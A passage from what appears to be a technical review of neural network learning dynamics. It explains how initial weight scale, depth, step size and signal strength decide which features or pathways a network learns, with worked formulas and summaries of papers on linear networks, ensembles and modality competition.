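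The size of this effect depends partly on how one measures a head start. Doubling every weight in a chain of L weights multiplies their product by 2^L. If the product itself has only a twofold head start, the stronger feature needs 2^(1−2/L) times the strength to overcome it, which is 1.26 at L = 3, 1.41 at L = 4 and never more than 2. Much of the threshold's growth with depth therefore comes from multiplying many slightly larger weights together.

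Small starting weights also slow training more in deeper chains. For a feature of strength a, the plateau before learning lasts about 1/[(L−2)aα^(L−2)] units of time. With a = 1 and α = 0.01, this is 100 units at L = 3 and 5,000 at L = 4. With α = 0.0001, it is 10,000 units at L = 3 and 50 million at L = 4.

### Random starting weights

The chance of an upset follows from the winning condition. As a worked calculation for balanced chains, let all the weights in chain i start at α|gᵢ|, where g₁ and g₂ are independent standard Gaussian draws. With L = 3 and small α, the weaker feature wins if |g₂|/|g₁| exceeds a₁/a₂, which has probability

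1 − (2/π)·arctan(a₁/a₂).

The weaker feature wins on 47% of seeds at δ = 0.1, 30% when the stronger feature is twice as strong, and 6% when it is ten times as strong. The stronger feature would need to be about 64 times as strong to win on 99% of seeds. α does not appear in the formula, so starting closer to zero doesn't make the outcome depend any less on the seed.

In the two-layer model, by contrast, smaller starting weights made upsets rarer. The three-layer rate for small α equals the two-layer rate in the limit of large α because in both cases the stronger feature leads when a₁|g₁| exceeds a₂|g₂|. But the leading feature accounts for nearly all of the prediction in the three-layer network, and only for the larger share of it in the lazy two-layer network.

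For deeper chains, (a₁/a₂)^(1/(L−2)) replaces a₁/a₂ in the formula. With four layers (L = 4), the weaker feature wins on 48%, 39% and 20% of seeds for the same three strength ratios. With ten layers, a feature twice as strong as its rival wins on only 53% of seeds.

These percentages would change if each layer had its own random draw, but α would still cancel. While the output is close to zero, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the percentage growth rate of both chains by α^(L−2), so their order of arrival doesn't change. A similar condition holds for some networks with curved activation functions, where the shape of the activation near zero plays the role of depth.

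### Two pathways for one feature

A head start matters most when the signal strengths are equal. Suppose a₁ = a₂ = 1 and one chain's weights start 1% larger than the other's. In a two-layer network, the chain with the head start supplies 50.5% of the prediction at any α, but in a three-layer network it supplies 88% at α = 0.01 and more than 99.99% at α = 0.0001.

Exact ties arise naturally when a network has several parallel routes from input to output, since any of them can learn the same feature. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied such networks in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. Each pathway is a stack of weight matrices, and the network adds up the pathways' outputs. In a linear network, the training data split into independent patterns, called singular modes, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. For wide networks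 with random weights, Shi and colleagues reduced the learning of each mode to one equation per pathway. When the mode is strong enough, these equations conserve the same quantity as the balanced chains, the difference between the two pathways' values of 1/u^(L−2).

In the limit of infinite width, the random starting differences vanish and the pathways share every mode evenly. At finite width, small differences remain, and deeper networks amplify them more. Shi and colleagues also varied the size of these differences while holding the typical size of the other weights fixed, and found that larger differences gave more lopsided solutions. This fits the winning condition, because the experiment changes the ratio between the starting values, whereas changing α does not.

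Shi and colleagues then trained networks with two pathways, each 1,000 units wide, on a small task with eight inputs and 15 outputs. With two layers, the pathways shared the modes roughly evenly. The split was already uneven with three and four layers, and by seven layers each of the strongest modes was largely in one pathway. Changing the seed changed which pathway that was, but they showed only two seeds for the seven-layer linear network, too few to estimate how often each pathway dominates. Replacing the linear units with ReLU or tanh (a smooth S-shaped activation) gave the same trend with depth.

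An experimenter can also create the head start deliberately. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, temporarily froze the weights of one of two pathways to model experiments in which covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently damaged its vision in that eye. In their reduced equations, freezing a pathway for the first 15 of 1,000 training epochs (passes through the data) shifted learning to the other pathway, and the shift grew with depth. Freezing it for equally long, starting at epoch 100, had a negligible effect.

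A four-layer network with 100 units per layer in each pathway shows how the residual produces this result. When Kleinman and colleagues froze one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every mode. When they froze it for 150 epochs in the middle of training, the free pathway took over only the four modes the network had not yet learned. In another experiment, with three-layer pathways, they froze one pathway early in training and permanently prevented the other from learning the second mode. After its release, the frozen pathway learned only that mode, because only that part of the residual was left.

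In all these runs, the whole network computes the same function whichever pathway wins. Which pathway won would matter if something later damaged or removed one of them.

### The neural race

Pathways can also differ in signal strength, even when they compute the same function. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed gated deep linear networks, in which switches turn pathways on or off for each example. Each active pathway is linear, but the switching lets the whole network compute nonlinear functions.

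The main task had several groups of inputs, called input domains, and an equal number of output domains. On each example, the network had to carry a signal from a chosen input domain to a chosen output domain. It could do this with a separate pathway for every pair of domains, or by translating all the inputs into one shared internal representation. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared one is capable of zero-shot generalization, which here means working on pairs of domains that never appeared together in training.

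The shared pathway learns faster because more of the training examples update its weights. Saxe and colleagues found that when P pairs use the same hidden pathway, its middle layer learns at a rate proportional to P and its outer layers at a rate proportional to √P. With ten input and ten output domains, a pathway that serves all 100 pairs therefore grows 10 to 100 times as fast, depending on the layer, as a dedicated one with weights of the same size. Differences this large can overcome most random head starts in the three-layer calculation above.

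The advantage is smaller when the training set includes fewer of the pairs. In simulations with ten domains on each side, the shared solution became reliable once the network trained on about 40% of the pairs. Below that level, errors on the untrained pairs were large. The result resembles a threshold in δ, although Saxe and colleagues measured error on untrained pairs instead of counting how many seeds ended in each solution.

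The initialization scale determines whether the pathways compete. Networks reached zero training error at every scale Saxe and colleagues tried, but only those with small initial weights generalized to untrained pairs. Networks with large initial weights were in the lazy regime. Each input domain kept its own random internal representation, and the network could fit the trained pairs without building a shared one.

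They confirmed the pattern on tasks made from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Rotations of the images defined the input domains, and permutations of the labels defined the output domains, giving 10,000 pairs for MNIST and 1,600 for CIFAR-10. When training covered about 40% of the pairs, the network again performed nearly as well on untrained pairs as on trained ones, and again only small initial weights gave zero-shot generalization. The network therefore had to leave the lazy regime for the shared solution to win in these experiments, but that solution also needed a large advantage in growth rate.

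### Unequal layers within a pathway

In two-layer pathways, a difference in how the starting weights divide between the layers can also produce a very uneven result. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a linear network with two hidden neurons that learn one target. They treated each neuron as a pathway and defined its imbalance as

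λ = h² − ‖w‖²,

where h is the neuron's output weight and ‖w‖ is the length of its vector of input weights. Gradient flow keeps λ constant. With standardized inputs and a target of strength s, the learning speed of a single pathway depends on √(4s² + λ²), so a larger imbalance makes it faster.

Jarvis and colleagues call a network specialized if the faster pathway finishes learning before the slower one begins. As the faster pathway learns, it reduces the residual, which keeps delaying the time at which the slower one would begin, so they tracked both pathways numerically. They mapped the outcome for output-heavy imbalances of up to 100 in the faster pathway and up to 20 in the slower one. The network specialized when the faster pathway's imbalance was large compared with the slower one's. When the imbalances were similar, both pathways learned part of the target.

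Here the two pathways split the prediction unevenly, but the faster one doesn't keep increasing its share as it does in deeper networks. If the input weights start near zero, the two contributions stay in the ratio λ₁ to λ₂, just as tied features keep their starting ratio in the earlier two-layer model. With imbalances of 100 and 1, the faster pathway supplies 99% of the prediction throughout training. The slower one counts as inactive in the phase diagram only because its contribution stays below a chosen threshold.

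Starting weights also affected specialization in experiments with nonlinear networks. Jarvis and colleagues trained two-neuron networks to imitate a single neuron. With both ReLU and sigmoidal activations, whether one neuron took over depended most on the asymmetry between the two initial output weights. The overall scale of the weights also mattered.

They also trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and is meant to give each number a separate meaning, such as colour or size. In its five-layer encoder, they multiplied the usual scale of the initial weights by a factor g in the earlier layers and by 1/g in the last. With smaller values of g, the network separated the meanings better at nearly the same reconstruction error. They ran only four seeds per setting, and better separation doesn't show that one of several redundant pathways excluded the others.

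### Large steps can undo the win

Large steps can take a network with one dominant pathway back to a shared solution, as Kim and Lee showed in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026). This happens because the two solutions differ in sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Gradient descent with step size η can settle at a solution only if its sharpness is below 2/η. Otherwise each step overshoots by more than the error it started with.

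Take H balanced pathways of depth L that learn one mode of strength 1, and let σₕ be the contribution of pathway h. The output's sensitivity to each of that pathway's L weights is σₕ^(1−1/L). With squared error, the sharpness of a solution that fits the data is the sum of the squared sensitivities,

L · Σₕ σₕ^(2−2/L).

With L layers and H pathways, the sharpness is L if one pathway supplies everything and L·H^(2/L−1) if all the pathways contribute equally. The single-pathway solution is therefore sharper by a factor of H^(1−2/L). With two layers this factor is 1, so stability doesn't favour either solution. With more layers, the even split is always the least sharp solution.

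One of Kim and Lee's examples has 20 layers and two pathways. The sharpness is 20 for the single-pathway solution and about 10.7 for the even split, so they are stable only at step sizes below 0.10 and 0.19, respectively. Below 0.10, the pathway that starts out larger wins and stays dominant. Between 0.10 and 0.19, only the even split is stable.

At these intermediate step sizes, the weights start small and the loss surface is nearly flat, so training follows gradient flow and one pathway pulls ahead. As that pathway approaches the target, the sharpness rises past 2/η, and the output starts to swing above and below the label. These swings don't cancel exactly, because if one step shrinks a weight by a small fraction x and the next has the opposite residual, the weight ends up smaller by a fraction of about (L−1)x². The dominant pathway has the larger x, so its weights shrink more, and the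 other pathway grows to make up the difference.

The transfer stops when the sharpness has fallen to 2/η, so most step sizes in this range restore only part of the balance. In the 20-layer example, the sharpness formula gives a split of about 88% to 12% at η = 0.125 and 77% to 23% at η = 0.15. The split becomes even only at the top of the range, η ≈ 0.19. Much larger steps can fail by pushing the dominant pathway's weights past zero. Kim and Lee calculated that a 20-layer chain avoids this at step sizes up to about 0.29.

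Their account of the first phase contains a slip that affects how strong the competition appears. They state that the ratio of the pathways' growth rates equals (σₕ/σₖ)^(L−1). The balanced equations give that exponent for the individual weights. A contribution is the product of L equal weights, σ = u^L, so it changes at the rate

dσ/dt = L u^(L−1) du/dt = L r σ^(2−2/L).

The exponent for contributions is therefore 2 − 2/L, which also appears in an equation that Kleinman and colleagues take from Arora and others. At L = 20, a pathway with twice its rival's contribution grows about 3.7 times as fast (2^1.9), whereas the stated exponent would make it grow about 500,000 times as fast. Their conclusion about the winner still holds, because any exponent above 1 widens the lead. Their sharpness formula uses the correct exponent.

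Kim and Lee proved that the imbalance shrinks near the even split, under an assumption about how the sharpness behaves while the output oscillates. They did not prove that every network with a dominant pathway gets near the even split, although their simulations support this. They also trained a two-pathway network with three layers and tanh activations. One pathway took over when the step size was small, but the two ended with nearly equal contributions when it was near the calculated upper limit. The formula gives a narrow range of step sizes at this depth, from 0.67 to 0.84 for a mode of strength 1, and the nonlinear networks typically needed slightly larger steps than the linear ones to balance fully.

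Large steps also reduced the advantage of a shallower pathway. When two pathways start equally small, the one with fewer layers wins under gradient flow because it grows faster near zero. Kim and Lee trained pairs of pathways with three, five or seven layers and found that large steps moved part of the prediction into the deeper one. This happens because moving a small contribution to the deeper pathway lowers the curvature in the shallow one and adds almost none in the deeper one. For a three-layer and a seven-layer pathway at strength 1, sharpness is lowest when the seven-layer pathway supplies about 19% of the prediction. Kim and Lee attribute the shift to the solution that uses only the shallow pathway being sharper than the one that uses only the deep pathway, but their own formula gives a sharpness of 3 for the three-layer pathway alone and 7 for the seven-layer pathway alone.

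Kim and Lee studied pathways that compete for the same mode, but the sharpness calculation extends to two features with different signal strengths. Feature i adds L·aᵢ^(2/L)·cᵢ^(2−2/L) to the sharpness, where aᵢ is its strength and cᵢ is its share of the prediction. In a 20-layer network, the sharpness is 20 if the prediction relies entirely on a feature of strength 1, and 18.7 if it relies entirely on one of strength 0.5. Large steps could therefore destabilize a complete win by either feature, including a win by the weaker feature that resulted from a lucky start.

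## Independent features in a randomly initialized linear network

The features and pathways in the last two sections competed for the same residual. When features instead explain different parts of the target, the initial scale mainly affects when the network learns each one.

A suitable model is a linear network with one hidden layer and several outputs. A matrix W₁ maps the inputs to the activity of w hidden units, and W₂ maps that activity to the outputs, so the network multiplies its inputs by A = W₂W₁. Every input feeds every hidden unit, unlike in the diagonal network.

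### Singular values as strengths

Suppose that a network with two inputs has to produce two outputs:

y₁ = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ and y₂ = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂.

Adding the two equations gives y₁ + y₂ = x₁ + x₂, and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂). The target therefore consists of two patterns. One links the sum of the inputs to the sum of the outputs with strength 1, and the other links the differences with strength 0.5. A network could get the sum exactly right and the difference completely wrong, so it must learn both patterns to match the target.

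The singular value decomposition finds such patterns for any matrix, and their strengths are called singular values. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a pattern's singular value determines how strongly the data drive its growth at the start of training, as signal strength did in the earlier models. Here the stronger pattern has an advantage of δ = 0.5.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied this decomposition to a small data set from which a network had to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. The animal–plant pattern has the larger singular value because it explains more of the data, and a network with small starting weights learns it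 first.

### The σ²w threshold

Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, analyzed linear networks whose weights all start as independent Gaussian draws with variance σ². Their result depends on σ²w, where w is the number of hidden units.

Each pattern in the target has an input side and an output side. The first layer turns the input side into a vector of hidden activity, and the second layer reads the output side from the hidden units along another vector. The dot product of these two vectors, s, measures how strongly the network currently represents the pattern. In a wide random network, both vectors start with a squared length of about σ²w, but their directions are unrelated, so s starts with a random sign and a magnitude of only about σ²√w.

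Training can raise s by turning the vectors toward each other or by lengthening them. While s is far below σ²w, a slight turn is enough and the lengths hardly change. Once s is far above σ²w, the vectors point almost the same way, so s can grow further only if they lengthen. By Tu and colleagues' formulas, the cosine of the angle between the vectors is about s/√(s² + σ⁴w²), which is 0.71 when s equals σ²w.

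The speed of learning is proportional to the sum of the two squared lengths, each of which is about √(s² + σ⁴w²). With learning rate η and a target strength s*, a pattern therefore follows

ds/dt = 2η √(s² + σ⁴w²) (s* − s).

If s stays far below σ²w, this becomes ds/dt ≈ 2ησ²w(s* − s). Every pattern then closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in a given time, whatever its strength. This is lazy learning. If s is far above σ²w, the equation becomes ds/dt ≈ 2ηs(s* − s), and the growth feeds on itself. Early on, the percentage growth rate is close to 2ηs*, so stronger patterns pull ahead. (The sinh formula for the diagonal network solves an equation of the same form.)

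The equation has an exact solution, which gives the learning times for the two-pattern example. In the table, both patterns start at s = 0 and time is in units of 1/η.

| σ²w | Time for the pattern of strength 1 to reach 90% | Time for the pattern of strength 0.5 to reach 90% | Progress of the weaker pattern when the stronger reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 60% |
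| 0.001 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 12% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 | 16.0 | 0.4% |

At σ²w = 10 the network learns the two patterns together. At 10⁻⁶ it has almost finished learning the stronger one before the weaker one becomes visible. In every row, the weaker pattern still reaches its full strength if training continues. As σ²w shrinks, the ratio of the two times approaches 2, the ratio of the strengths, while the gap between the times keeps growing in proportion to log(1/σ²w).

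The threshold applies to each pattern separately, so a network can be lazy for some patterns and rich for others. If σ²w lies well below one target strength and well above another, the stronger pattern crosses the threshold and speeds up while the weaker one stays lazy throughout. Tu and colleagues call this the mixed regime. They proved that their description holds with high probability for networks much wider than the number of inputs and outputs, and it matched their simulations of many narrower networks.

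### Luck averages out in wide networks

The lazy start also keeps independent patterns from getting stuck when their random starting values have the wrong sign. If σ²w were zero in the equation, the speed would be 2η|s|, so such a pattern would rise to zero and stop there. Tu and colleagues point out that this would happen to each pattern with probability one half, so the network would learn only a random subset of the patterns. With a positive σ²w, the speed at s = 0 is 2ησ²ws*, so training moves the pattern past zero.

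Randomness can still affect which pattern comes first, but its influence shrinks with width. Early in training, the part of the two vectors that they have in common grows exponentially, and its starting size is a sum over all the hidden units. That sum varies between seeds by a fraction of about √(2/w). With 1,000 hidden units, σ²w = 0.001 and a stronger pattern of strength 1, an advantage of about 2% is enough for it to reach half its strength first on 99% of seeds. At σ²w = 10⁻⁶, about 1% is enough. (This calculation ignores the small overlaps between different patterns in the hidden layer.)

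A wide two-layer network therefore learns patterns in a predictable order when one has only a slight advantage over another. The advantage required shrinks slowly with the starting weights, as it did for two redundant features in the diagonal network.

### Exact solutions from small and unequal starts

The limit of small starting weights was solved a decade earlier by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. They assumed uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns separate in the hidden layer. If a pattern of strength s* starts at s₀, its strength at time t is

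s(t) = s* e^(2ηs*t) / (e^(2ηs*t) − 1 + s*/s₀).

This S-shaped curve produces the plateaus and sudden drops in error described earlier. If both patterns start at the same tiny value ε, each takes a time of about ln(s*/ε)/(ηs*) to come within ε of its full strength s*. Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength.

The 2018 paper shows that in a network with no hidden layer, a pattern that starts at zero instead grows as s* multiplied by (1 − e^(−ηt)). At any moment, every pattern has reached the same fraction of its final strength, as in the lazy limit of the two-layer network. The order in which patterns appear therefore depends on both the data and the second layer of weights. It also depends on the training method, because some optimizers learn strong and weak patterns in parallel.

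Simulations that started from small random weights followed the S-shaped curves closely, even though these weights don't separate the patterns at first. The patterns interfere with one another in the hidden layer, which pushes them into separate directions. A network with tanh activations behaved similarly on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

A network with fewer hidden units than patterns cannot represent them all, and interference becomes exclusion. Saxe and colleagues describe how the only stable solution then contains the strongest patterns, one for each hidden unit. With one hidden unit and the two patterns above, the network ends up with the pattern of strength 1 and never learns the other. Any solution that uses the weaker pattern instead is unstable, so a small disturbance is enough for training to leave it. This exclusion comes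 from a lack of capacity and doesn't require a small starting scale.

With three or more layers, a weaker feature that starts with larger weights can be learned before a stronger one, but both are still learned. For example, suppose two balanced chains of three weights learn separate patterns of strength 1 and 0.5. If all the weights start at 0.01, the plateaus last about 100 and 200 units of time. If the weaker pattern's weights start at 0.03 instead, its plateau lasts only about 67 units, so it is learned first. The stronger pattern is still learned after about 100 units, because learning the weaker one doesn't reduce its residual. If the two features had been redundant, the same difference in initial weights would have permanently prevented the stronger one from being learned.

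Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact two-layer solution to layers of unequal size. They assumed that the weights satisfy

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI,

where I is the identity matrix. Every direction in the hidden layer then has the same imbalance λ, defined as in the earlier two-neuron network. For starting weights aligned with the target, their solution has the same form as the single-pattern equation, with |λ|/2 in place of σ²w. As λ approaches zero, small starting weights give S-shaped curves and sequential learning. As λ becomes large in either direction, the curves become exponential and the patterns develop together.

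An imbalance of 2 therefore has the same effect as σ²w = 1, even if the network's initial output is zero. The patterns of strength 1 and 0.5 then reach 90% at almost the same time, after 0.97 and 1.10 units of time. So a small initial output doesn't guarantee sequential learning, just as it didn't guarantee rich training in the diagonal network with unequal layers.

Dominé and colleagues argue that standard random initialization comes close to their balance condition in large networks, because each entry of the matrix on the left settles near its average. That is not enough to predict the regime, because the many small entries have a large combined effect. If both layers have the same variance and there are as many inputs as outputs, the σ²w threshold remains even though the average imbalance is zero, which alone would suggest rich training at small output scales. Tu and colleagues showed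 that, in a wide network, some directions in the hidden layer have an imbalance of about +σ²w and others about −σ²w, and these don't cancel in their effect on learning speed.

### Five patterns and a lot of noise

Sequential learning is useful when the strong patterns are real and the weak ones are noise. Tu and colleagues studied a d × d target matrix A* with only a small number K of patterns. The network trains on A* + E, where E is random noise, but the test error measures the network's distance from A* alone.

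The strengths of the true patterns grow in proportion to d, whereas those of the noise patterns grow only as √d when the entries of E are independent. Let the width be d^p and the variance of the starting weights be d^q, with q negative. The threshold σ²w is then d^(p+q), which gives two regimes for large d:

- If p + q is greater than 1, the threshold lies above every true pattern. The whole network stays lazy, and the test error never approaches zero.
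- If p + q is less than 1, the K true patterns cross the threshold and speed up. At a suitable time, the network has fitted them but hardly any of the noise, so its test error is close to zero.

The result covers networks wider than d whose initial outputs shrink as d grows, which requires p + 2q < 0. The lazy regime also requires p + q > 1, so it needs p > 2. With 1,000 inputs, the width would have to exceed about a million, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why lazy training is rare in practice. The boundary also depends on the target, so the same starting weights can be small for one task and large for another. If A* had many patterns with strengths of order √d instead of a few of order d, the network would already be lazy at p + q > ½.

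In the main experiment, d was 500, A* contained five patterns, and the exponents were p = 2.25 and q = −1.85. These values give about 1.2 million hidden units and a threshold of about 12. The five true patterns had strengths of around 220, and the strongest noise patterns reached about 45. The five largest singular values grew faster as they crossed the threshold and converged before the rest. The full matrix form of the single-pattern equation closely matched gradient descent.

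The separation was incomplete. According to the single-pattern equation, the noise patterns had reached roughly 30% of their strength when the true patterns reached 90% of theirs. Test error was lowest in the short period after the true patterns had converged and before the noise patterns had. With further training, the network also fits the noise, because the residual from the noise continues to drive learning.

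A lazy network has no such period. The noise in this experiment was about as large overall as the true matrix, and a lazy network learns both in the same proportion. Its test error is lowest when training stops halfway, and even then about half of the initial error remains.

Tu and colleagues also mapped the lowest test error over a grid of 35 variances and 35 widths, with d = 200. The error was small in the region where the theory predicts rich training, and the network found about the right number of patterns there. Moving further into this region improved the separation but required more training steps. They used the same target and noise for every grid point, so the map doesn't show how much the results vary between data sets.

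The network learns weak patterns later, so stopping early leaves them out, whether or not they are noise. If A* had contained a sixth pattern of strength 30, stopping at the lowest test error would also have left out much of it.

### Delay and exclusion

Features in real data often overlap only partly. Suppose the label y and two features x₁ and x₂ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the features have correlations c₁ and c₂ with the label. If the features' errors are independent given the label, the average of x₁x₂ is c₁c₂.

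Let the network learn the first feature alone. With squared error, the best coefficient on x₁ is c₁, which leaves the residual y − c₁x₁. The push on the second feature is the average of this residual times x₂:

c₂ − c₁ · c₁c₂ = c₂(1 − c₁²).

Before the network learns the first feature, the push on the second is c₂. Learning the first multiplies this push by 1 − c₁², so it reaches zero only if the first feature predicts the label perfectly. With c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.8, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.152.

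In the two-layer diagonal network with very small, equal starting weights, this factor determines how long the second feature takes to appear. With c₂ = 0.8, it takes 1.7 times as long as the first feature if c₁ = 0.9, 13 times as long if c₁ = 0.99, and 125 times as long if c₁ = 0.999. Without the first feature present, it would have taken at most 1.25 times as long as the first feature did. A smaller α lengthens all these times together, so a fixed training budget is more likely to end before the second feature appears.

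If training continues, the starting scale does not affect the final result. For c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.8, only one pair of coefficients minimises the error, about 0.67 on the first feature and 0.32 on the second. The first coefficient rises to nearly 0.9 and then falls as the network learns the second feature.

When c₁ is exactly 1 and c₂ is still 0.8, only the first feature can permanently exclude the other. Once the network has learned the first feature, nothing is left for the second to explain. If a head start lets the network learn the second feature first, the push on the first is still 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the first eventually takes over the whole prediction. The starting weights can decide which feature wins permanently only when both features predict the label perfectly on the training data.

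## Two views of one class: when the seed picks the feature

A feature that doesn't predict every label can still permanently keep a network from learning another feature if the network can memorize the exceptions. For example, most photographs of cars show both wheels and headlights, and either is enough to recognize a car. A few show only one, such as a picture taken from the front that hides the wheels. A network that has learned only headlights gets most car pictures right, and it can fit the remaining training pictures by memorizing their individual details. It then reaches 100% training accuracy without learning about wheels.

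Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, used this idea to explain why ensembles work. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. In the simplest kind, the networks have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their seeds. Averaging them often improves test accuracy, even when every network fits the training data perfectly and all are about equally accurate alone. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the seed decides which feature each network learns for each class, so different networks fail on different images.

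### The multi-view model

The simplest version has two classes with two features each. In 80% of the images of a class, both of its features appear at full strength. Another 10% show only the first feature, and the last 10% show only the second. Every image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye. A network that learns one feature per class can classify the 80% that show both features and half of the rest, so its test accuracy is 90%.

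The formal version has k classes, and the proofs hold when k is large. Each image has k² patches, and each feature is a direction that appears in a few of them. A fraction μ of the images are "single-view", meaning that one of the class's two features is much weaker than the other. Every patch also contains noise, including tiny amounts of all the features. These amounts are at most k^(−1.5) per patch, but over k² patches they can add up to √k, far more than the real signal of about 1. A linear classifier would add them up, so the network needs an activation that suppresses small inputs.

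The network computes a score for each class i,

Fᵢ(x) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ(wᵢᵣ·xₚ),

where the sums run over the class's m neurons and over the patches xₚ. The prediction is the class with the highest score. The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU with a threshold β:

- σ(z) = 0 for z below 0
- σ(z) = z^q/(qβ^(q−1)) for z between 0 and β
- σ(z) = z − (1 − 1/q)β for z above β

The exponent q is at least 3, and Allen-Zhu and Li mostly use q = 4. Training changes only the weights wᵢᵣ, which start as Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1/√k.

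### How one feature takes over

A neuron's alignment with a feature, Γ, is the dot product of its weights with the feature's direction. While Γ is small, the neuron is in the curved part of the activation, where the slope, and therefore the growth rate of Γ, is proportional to Γ^(q−1). With q = 4, a neuron with twice the alignment gains alignment eight times as fast.

Suppose q = 4, β = 1, and the best-aligned neurons for two equally strong features start at 0.10 and 0.08. While both are in the curved region, 1/Γ² falls at the same speed for both. When the first neuron's alignment reaches 1, its value of 1/Γ² has fallen from 100 to 1. The other neuron's value has fallen from 156 to 57, which puts its alignment at 0.13. The ratio between the two alignments has grown from 1.25 to more than 7. In the class score, the ratio is more than 3,000 because the output depends on the fourth power of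 the alignment.

The same process separates neurons that respond to the same feature, so the neuron with the best initial alignment soon produces nearly all of the response to that feature. With m neurons per class, the competition is between the best of m random alignments with wheels and the best of m with headlights.

The winner's lead becomes permanent because the gradient vanishes. With the cross-entropy loss, each training example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, which acts as the residual, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Once the network has learned headlights, p is close to 1 for every car with visible headlights, including those that also show wheels. In the two-class example, 90% of car images initially push the network to learn wheels, but only 10% still do after it has learned headlights. The alignment with wheels is also still close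 to its starting value, where it grows most slowly.

The network fits the remaining images by memorizing the random noise in each one. In the linear model of the previous section, the residual left by an imperfect feature eventually led the model to learn the second feature. Here memorization removes that residual from the training set, but the network still makes errors on new images. Allen-Zhu and Li's example settings leave about k^0.2 single-view training images per class, or between two and three when k = 100.

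### Single networks, ensembles and distillation

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, with probability close to 1, a single network classifies every training image correctly and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. In nearly every class, it learns only one of the two features. The error is close to μ/2 whichever feature wins, because single-view images lack each feature equally often. Test accuracy therefore barely changes from seed to seed even though the learned features do, so similar accuracies are not evidence that the same feature wins every time.

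Their second theorem covers an average of several independently trained networks. The average has a test error of at most 0.001μ, and the number of networks needed grows only as a power of log k. If each feature wins on half of all seeds, the chance that none of ten networks has learned a given feature is 1 in 1,024. On an image that shows only wheels, the networks that missed wheels add almost nothing to any class's score, so a few networks that learned wheels can decide the prediction.

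These two theorems don't require the features to be equally strong. Even if one is consistently stronger than the other, the random initialization can still reverse the order in which the network learns them.

The theory also covers knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to match another model's output scores as well as the labels. In the two-class example, an ensemble that has learned all four features scores the two classes in the ratio 2 to 0.1 for an image with a faint trace of the other class. A single network that missed the feature behind that trace would give 2 to 0. To match the ensemble, the new network has to learn the missing features, even though it could fit the labels without them. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the new network's test error also falls to at most 0.001μ.

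In self-distillation, the new network instead learns from a single network with the same architecture. If the two features of each class are equally strong, two independent networks learn the same one in about half of the classes. Together they learn about three quarters of the features, so combining them should lower the error to about μ/4. The theorem bounds the error at 0.26μ.

### A winning condition for two modalities

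In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) applied the same mechanism to networks with two kinds of input, or modalities, such as a product's photograph and title. Each modality has its own encoder with m neurons per class, and the network adds the two encoders' outputs. Each class has one feature in each modality. Either feature is usually enough to identify the class, so the two compete.

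For a given class, let Γᵣ(0) be the best initial alignment in modality r. Let dᵣ be the signal strength, which in this model is proportional to the average of z^q over the class's training examples, where z is the size of the feature. In the curved region,

dΓᵣ/dt ≈ dᵣ Γᵣ^(q−1).

This is the growth equation for deep chains with q in place of the number of layers, so modality 1 wins if

Γ₁(0)·d₁^(1/(q−2)) > Γ₂(0)·d₂^(1/(q−2)).

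Huang and colleagues require the left side to be larger by a small margin, which shrinks as the number of classes grows. They prove that the losing encoder's alignment then stays near its starting size throughout training. The chance that neither modality wins by this margin goes to zero as the number of classes grows.

Multiplying all the starting weights by α multiplies both sides of the condition by α, so the scale cancels here too, provided the best alignments start below the threshold. Suppose the weights in the earlier example start 100 times larger, with alignments of 10 and 8, and a copy of opposite sign cancels the initial output. Both neurons are then on the straight part of the activation, where the slope is 1. Training changes both alignments by the same amount, so the features share the prediction equally even though one started with a larger alignment. Reducing α from a large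 value therefore changes the outcome from sharing to a single winning feature, but once the neurons start in the curved region, reducing it further does not change each feature's odds of winning.

A practical network might start on either side of this boundary. The theory sets the initial scale at 1/√k and the threshold at one over some power of log k, so the starting weights are far below the threshold when k is large enough. With 100 classes, the initial scale is 0.1, and the best of ten alignments is typically about 0.15. This is below the threshold if the threshold is 1/ln 100 ≈ 0.22, but well above it if the threshold is 1/(ln 100)² ≈ 0.05.

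An ordinary ReLU has no curved region. In a deeper network, three or more multiplied layers can produce the same kind of growth, but the theorems don't cover that case.

The formula for d also shows which properties of a feature help it win. With q = 4, doubling a feature's size multiplies d by 16, which is equivalent to a fourfold head start. Doubling the share of examples that contain the feature only doubles d, equivalent to a head start of √2. A feature of size 2 that appears in half of a class's examples therefore has a clear advantage over a feature of size 1 that appears in all of them. If the rarer feature wins, the examples without it still push the network to learn the other feature, so the network learns the rarer one first but may still learn both.

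### How often the weaker feature wins

Huang and colleagues proved that each modality wins a given class with probability at least m^(−O(1)), or one over a fixed power of m, the number of neurons. This holds even when one modality's signal is much stronger, so the stronger modality is never certain to win.

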